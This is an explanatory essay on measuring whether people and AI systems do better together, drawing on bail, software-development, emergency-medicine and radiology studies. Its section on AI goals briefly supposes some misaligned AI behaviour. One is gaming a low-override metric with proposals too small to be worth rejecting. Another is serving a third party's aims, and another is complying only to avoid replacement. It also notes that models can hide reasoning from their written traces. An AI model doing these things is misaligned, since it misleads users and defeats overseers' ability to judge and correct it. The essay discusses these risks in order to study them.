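Suppose the retired man's daughter asks whether the AI complements her father. She might mean that he and the AI handle his bills better together than either would alone, or that the AI serves what he wants. To check the first, she needs his score alone, the AI's score alone, their score together, and the right answer for every bill. This is fairly easy with bills, because a bank statement shows which ones he paid twice. In many other tasks, at least one of the scores or the right answers is missing.

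### When nobody sees what would have happened

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of a tool that recommends one or the other, based on the person's age and criminal history. The judge saw the recommendation in randomly selected hearings.

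The court later learns whether someone released without bail missed a court date or committed a crime. But when the judge demands cash, nobody learns what the person would have done without that condition, so nobody can count how often the judge demanded cash needlessly, with or without the tool.

Randomisation gets around part of this problem. Because chance decided which hearings had the tool, both groups should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well if released without bail. The judge either released these people, which the court can see, or demanded cash from them needlessly, which it can't. If the judge safely released 3 more of them per 100 hearings with the tool, the judge must also have demanded cash needlessly from 3 fewer:

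$$\text{needless bail}_{\text{with}} - \text{needless bail}_{\text{without}} = \text{safe releases}_{\text{without}} - \text{safe releases}_{\text{with}}$$

Researchers can therefore work out how much the tool changed the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

The AI alone is harder to score because the tool never decided a case. In 9.4% of the hearings without its advice, the judge demanded cash where the tool would have recommended release, so the outcome under the tool's choice is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore only calculate a range for the difference between the tool and the judge, but a range can be enough to show which makes fewer errors. In another 20.7% of hearings, the judge released someone for whom the tool would have demanded cash, so the court saw how that person behaved. If 80% of those people behaved well, the tool would make about 12.4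 more errors than the judge on these cases per 100 hearings. Even if the tool were right in all 9.4 cases with unknown outcomes, it would still make 3 more errors overall.

The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of hearings after seeing its recommendation and in 69.9% without seeing it, but was no more accurate with it. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, largely because it would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often. A county that tracked only how often the judge agreed with the tool might have concluded that the tool was helping.

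These are interim results from one county. The method also defines an error by what someone would do if released without bail. So cash bail counts as the correct decision for a person who would commit a crime whatever the judge decided, even though it would not prevent the crime.

### When people won't work without the AI

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

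The result concerns the AI tools of that time, and METR began a new trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this trial ran into difficulty because better tools had made many developers unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

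A developer in the trial said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has five tasks like that and five that take 4 hours either way. All ten would take 30 hours with AI and 120 without. If the developer submits only the five 4-hour tasks, the trial will show no time saved by using AI.

METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of its size. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

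One solution is to compare two AIs instead. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This design gives everyone the same task without requiring anyone to give up AI. But it shows only how much more one AI helps than another, not whether either group did better than people without AI or than the AI alone.

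Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display that would otherwise have taken weeks but matters little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

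Seven people said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at published work by two of them, and judged that both were exaggerating. Most people's answers to different questions were fairly consistent, but that doesn't show they were accurate. Estimates based on records of AI use can also be inaccurate. METR (2026) examined an estimate, based on chatbot transcripts, that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%. METR thinks the implied gain in output, about 17%, is probably too high, because people's queries to Claude may not represent the rest of their work.

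A test of performance complementarity doesn't require the person's score without AI if the AI is clearly better than the person. A test of augmentation always requires that score, which becomes harder to get as people stop working without AI and perhaps lose some of their skill.

### Does the person know something the AI doesn't?

Researchers can sometimes learn whether a pair has any chance of beating the AI before anyone builds one. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give a test for whether experts use information that is missing from an algorithm's data:

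1. Find pairs of past cases that look the same in the data.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting set of decisions.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the expert knows only what is in the data, the swaps should not add errors on average. If the swaps nearly always add errors, the expert can tell apart cases that the algorithm cannot.

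Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score summarised nine facts about the patient. A rule of admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the doctors. The doctors admitted almost everyone, including 99% of the patients who needed hospital care, while the rule would have admitted 73% of those patients. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in only 2. The swap would have made no difference in the other pairs, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

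So the doctors knew something useful, although a simple rule was right more often. They could, for instance, ask whether a patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out. An algorithm limited to those nine facts could not replace this knowledge, but one with fuller records might. Alur and colleagues regard passing the test as necessary for complementarity but not sufficient. The test also needs many closely matched cases, which are rare when the data include hundreds of facts about each patient.

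Even useful knowledge may change nothing. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a hospital should care only about knowledge that would change what it does. Let $a$ be the best action given the AI's prediction, $b$ the probabilities after the person has added what they know, and $r_a(b)$ the expected reward of action $a$ under those probabilities. The value of consulting the person is

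$$\mathbb{E}_b\Big[\max_{a'} r_{a'}(b) - r_a(b)\Big]$$

which is the average loss from sticking with the AI's action after hearing from the person.

Suppose an AI gives a patient a 40% chance of needing hospital care, and a doctor's examination will revise this to 20% or 60% with equal probability. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the hospital should admit patients whose chance is above 50%, so it would send this patient home based on the AI's prediction alone. The examination changes that decision only if the chance rises to 60%. Admitting the patient is then worth 0.6 and sending them home 0.4, so the examination gains 0.2 half the time, or 0.1 on average. Now suppose that admitting someone who needs care is worth 5 instead of 1. The hospital should then admit anyone whose chance is above one in six, which includes this patient at 20%, 40% or 60%. The examination is now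 worth nothing because it can't change the decision, even though the doctor learns just as much from it.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar found the same effect with five radiologists, who each looked for five conditions, and an AI that reads chest X-rays. When correctly clearing a healthy patient counted as much as correctly finding a condition, the radiologists' knowledge tended to have more decision value on the images where it improved the prediction more. When clearing a healthy patient counted five times as much, the radiologists' knowledge had no estimated decision value in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. It also had none in 97% of the cases where a radiologist and the AI disagreed most.

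This is a good reason not to send a case to a doctor just because the doctor knows something extra. But the calculation gives an upper limit, since it assumes the hospital combines the doctor's knowledge with the AI's prediction perfectly. It also requires someone to say how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, just as the verdict on the retired man depended on $w$.

### Finding out why a pair falls short

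A low score for the pair doesn't show whether the person followed the AI too often, too seldom or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) distinguishes mistakes in how often the person follows the AI from mistakes in which cases they follow it. It compares the real person with an ideal one who has the same information, and with one who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but in the best cases.

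Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI shows high confidence on 60 of them and is right on 54. It shows low confidence on the other 40 and is right on 16. An ideal person would follow the AI on the 60 and keep their own answer on the 40, which gives $54 + 24 = 78$ right answers. The real person follows the AI on only 30 questions, picked without regard to its confidence, and gets 42 right on average. If all 30 had come from the high-confidence group, the average would have been 54. So the person loses 24 right answers by following the AI too rarely and 12 by following it on the wrong questions. Making the confidence display clearer could recover at most the 12, unless it also led the person to follow the AI more often.

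People also differ in how well they work with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate separately how able each person is alone and with an AI, while allowing for the difficulty of the questions. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, and each person has one ability for working alone and another for working with the AI. Someone who gets half the medium questions right alone and half the hard ones right with an AI has the same raw score both times, but the model gives them a higher ability with the AI. In data on 667 people, the two abilities were distinct. People who were better at understanding another's perspective did better with the AI, but no better alone. A trial on one group of people may therefore say little about another group, even if both are equally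 good at the task itself.

Most tests of AI involve no people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, propose *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI solve the tasks together. They argue that developers improve what they measure, so tests of AI alone push them towards replacing people. A centaur evaluation would supply the joint score missing from Microsoft's study of diagnosis. It is slower and more expensive than an automatic test, and the results depend on who takes part. The joint score also needs to be compared with the AI's score alone, because a person who accepts every answer from an excellent AI will get an excellent result, and a developer could raise that result further by making the AI better at working alone.

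### What should a larger team have to beat?

A hospital case may involve a family doctor, a specialist and two AI systems. The usual baseline is whichever member makes the fewest errors overall. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses a stricter one, the best member on each separate case. With $\ell_{ij}$ for the loss of member $j$ on case $i$, and $n$ cases,

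$$\frac1n\sum_i \min_j \ell_{ij} \;\le\; \min_j \frac1n\sum_i \ell_{ij}$$

The left side is the stricter baseline. In Hemmer and colleagues' imaginary set of 25 decisions, the pair makes 9 errors, fewer than the usual baseline of 13 but more than the stricter baseline of 5.

Ferrario proves that a pair that always adopts one partner's answer can't beat the stricter baseline either, however the task is scored. On a yes-or-no question, a team whose final probability lies between its members' probabilities also can't beat it under most common scoring rules. But when the task is to estimate a quantity, a team can beat the baseline with an answer between its members' estimates. If one doctor estimates a dose at 90, another at 110, and the right dose is 100, their average is more accurate than either estimate.

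Ferrario suggests that if the stricter baseline is right for high-stakes decisions, researchers will have to change how they study complementarity. But that baseline assumes someone who always knows which member to believe, and no hospital can hire such a person. The baseline is useful for measuring how much of its members' knowledge a team leaves unused. A hospital deciding whether to keep a team should instead compare that team with arrangements it could really have, including smaller teams. For example, a doctor, a nurse and an AI together may beat each member alone and still do no better than the doctor and the AI without the nurse.

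### Why a log can't show what the AI is aiming at

Even if the daughter had every score, she would not know whether the AI serves her father's goals. The bank's records show which payments were mistakes, but nothing records his goals independently of what he says and does, and no one can identify them from behaviour alone.

She might look at how often he overrides the AI. Suppose it proposed what to do with 100 bills and he overrode it twice. At least three explanations fit:

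| Explanation | Proposals he would reject if he thought about them | Those he noticed | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| He agrees with the AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| He relies on it too much | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Overriding is too much trouble | 20 | 20 | 2 |

In the second case he has stopped reading most of the proposals. In the third he reads them all, but he has to go through six menus to override one, and only two of the bad proposals matter enough for him to bother. The log shows 98 proposals accepted and 2 overridden in each case.

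The daughter could tell these explanations apart by changing something. With her father's consent, she could randomly select some bills for which he can override the AI with a single tap, and others for which he must decide before he sees the AI's proposal. The explanations predict different rates of disagreement:

| Explanation | Overriding takes one tap | He decides first |
|---|---|---|
| He agrees with the AI | 2% | 2% |
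| He relies on it too much | 2% | 20% |
| Overriding is too much trouble | 20% | 20% |

With 50 bills of each kind, this is a difference between about 1 disagreement and about 10, which she would probably notice. She needs both changes because neither alone separates all three explanations. Some disagreements when he decides first will come from his failing memory rather than from what he wants, so she should show him both answers afterwards and ask which he prefers. The experiment may also change his habits, for instance by making him read the proposals more carefully.

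It is encouraging if she finds that he really does agree with the AI, but his agreement doesn't establish the AI's goal. An AI that worked for a doughnut chain could learn to propose only stops that the driver would accept, and he would rarely override it either. A developer who rewards an AI for low override rates encourages it to avoid objections, which it can do by helping or by proposing changes too small to be worth rejecting.

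A more informative test uses a situation in which two possible objectives would lead the AI to act differently. For example, the father could tell the AI that he now wants to handle all payments to his grandchildren himself, even if he makes more mistakes. An AI that serves his wishes would have a reason to step back from those payments, while one that only minimises mistakes would not. If the AI steps back, this counts against the simplest rival explanation, that it only minimises mistakes, but not against the possibility that it complies to avoid losing its job.

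In a laboratory, researchers can create a record of a person's goal by assigning it, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they gave Minecraft players a plan of a house. They can then check whether the AI works out the goal and helps with it. When people use AI at home, researchers have no such plan to compare with the result. An AI's written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence of its aims, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down and have more control over what they write.

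### Should complementarity be the goal at all?

A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI must decide whether to trust it before anyone knows if it is right. Ferrario and colleagues argue that past performance complementarity can help the patient decide, because it is evidence that the doctor and the AI follow a reliable process. They draw on *reliabilism*, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right.

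Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity as *defeasible* evidence of reliability, meaning that further facts can outweigh it. Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability. A doctor who always follows an AI that never makes a mistake is perfectly reliable, even though the pair can't beat the AI alone. Complementarity isn't sufficient either, because a pair can beat both its members and still do badly. They would therefore also ask whether the task measures the right thing, whether someone has tested the pair under its actual working conditions, and whether the hospital trains its staff, monitors errors and checks again after each software update.

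One of their examples is Jack, a mathematics student who uses a free language model that often makes mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations and checks them against his textbook, so he catches many of its errors and it catches some of his. Jack and the model have a good record together, which gives a classmate who has forgotten the homework some reason to accept their answers. The classmate would have a stronger reason if someone had tested the model properly on such problems.

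Ferrario and colleagues also want the improvement to be worth the effort. If $\Delta$ is how far the pair's loss falls below that of its better member, and $c$ is the cost of working together, they call complementarity *efficient* when

$$\frac{\Delta}{c} > \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that an institution will accept. Suppose a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition program together make one error fewer per 100 recordings than the better of them would alone, and this takes 50 extra hours. That is 0.02 errors avoided per hour. A laboratory that requires 0.05 should let the two work separately and spend the time on its backlog. Another laboratory might reasonably accept less, so they ask institutions to state and justify their choice of $\lambda$. They also advise regulators against making complementarity a legal requirement, because organisations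 would then aim for a narrow win over the baseline and neglect everything else.

This argument is persuasive for the patient, who needs a diagnosis that is usually right and has little reason to care whether the doctor and the AI together do better than the better of the two alone. It is less persuasive for a hospital that employs the doctor only to make diagnoses more accurate, because the hospital needs to know whether the doctor improves on the AI, and training and monitoring cannot replace that comparison. Ferrario and colleagues also give no general way to weigh their indicators against each other, so two careful people could look at the same record and disagree about whether the pair is reliable. And a good record goes out of date when the developer replaces the model or the doctor's skills change.

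Their account also takes the task as given. The daughter can use it to judge whether her father and the AI together pay the bills reliably, though the AI alone is even more reliable. She has to ask him whether he wants anything from the arrangement besides correctly paid bills.
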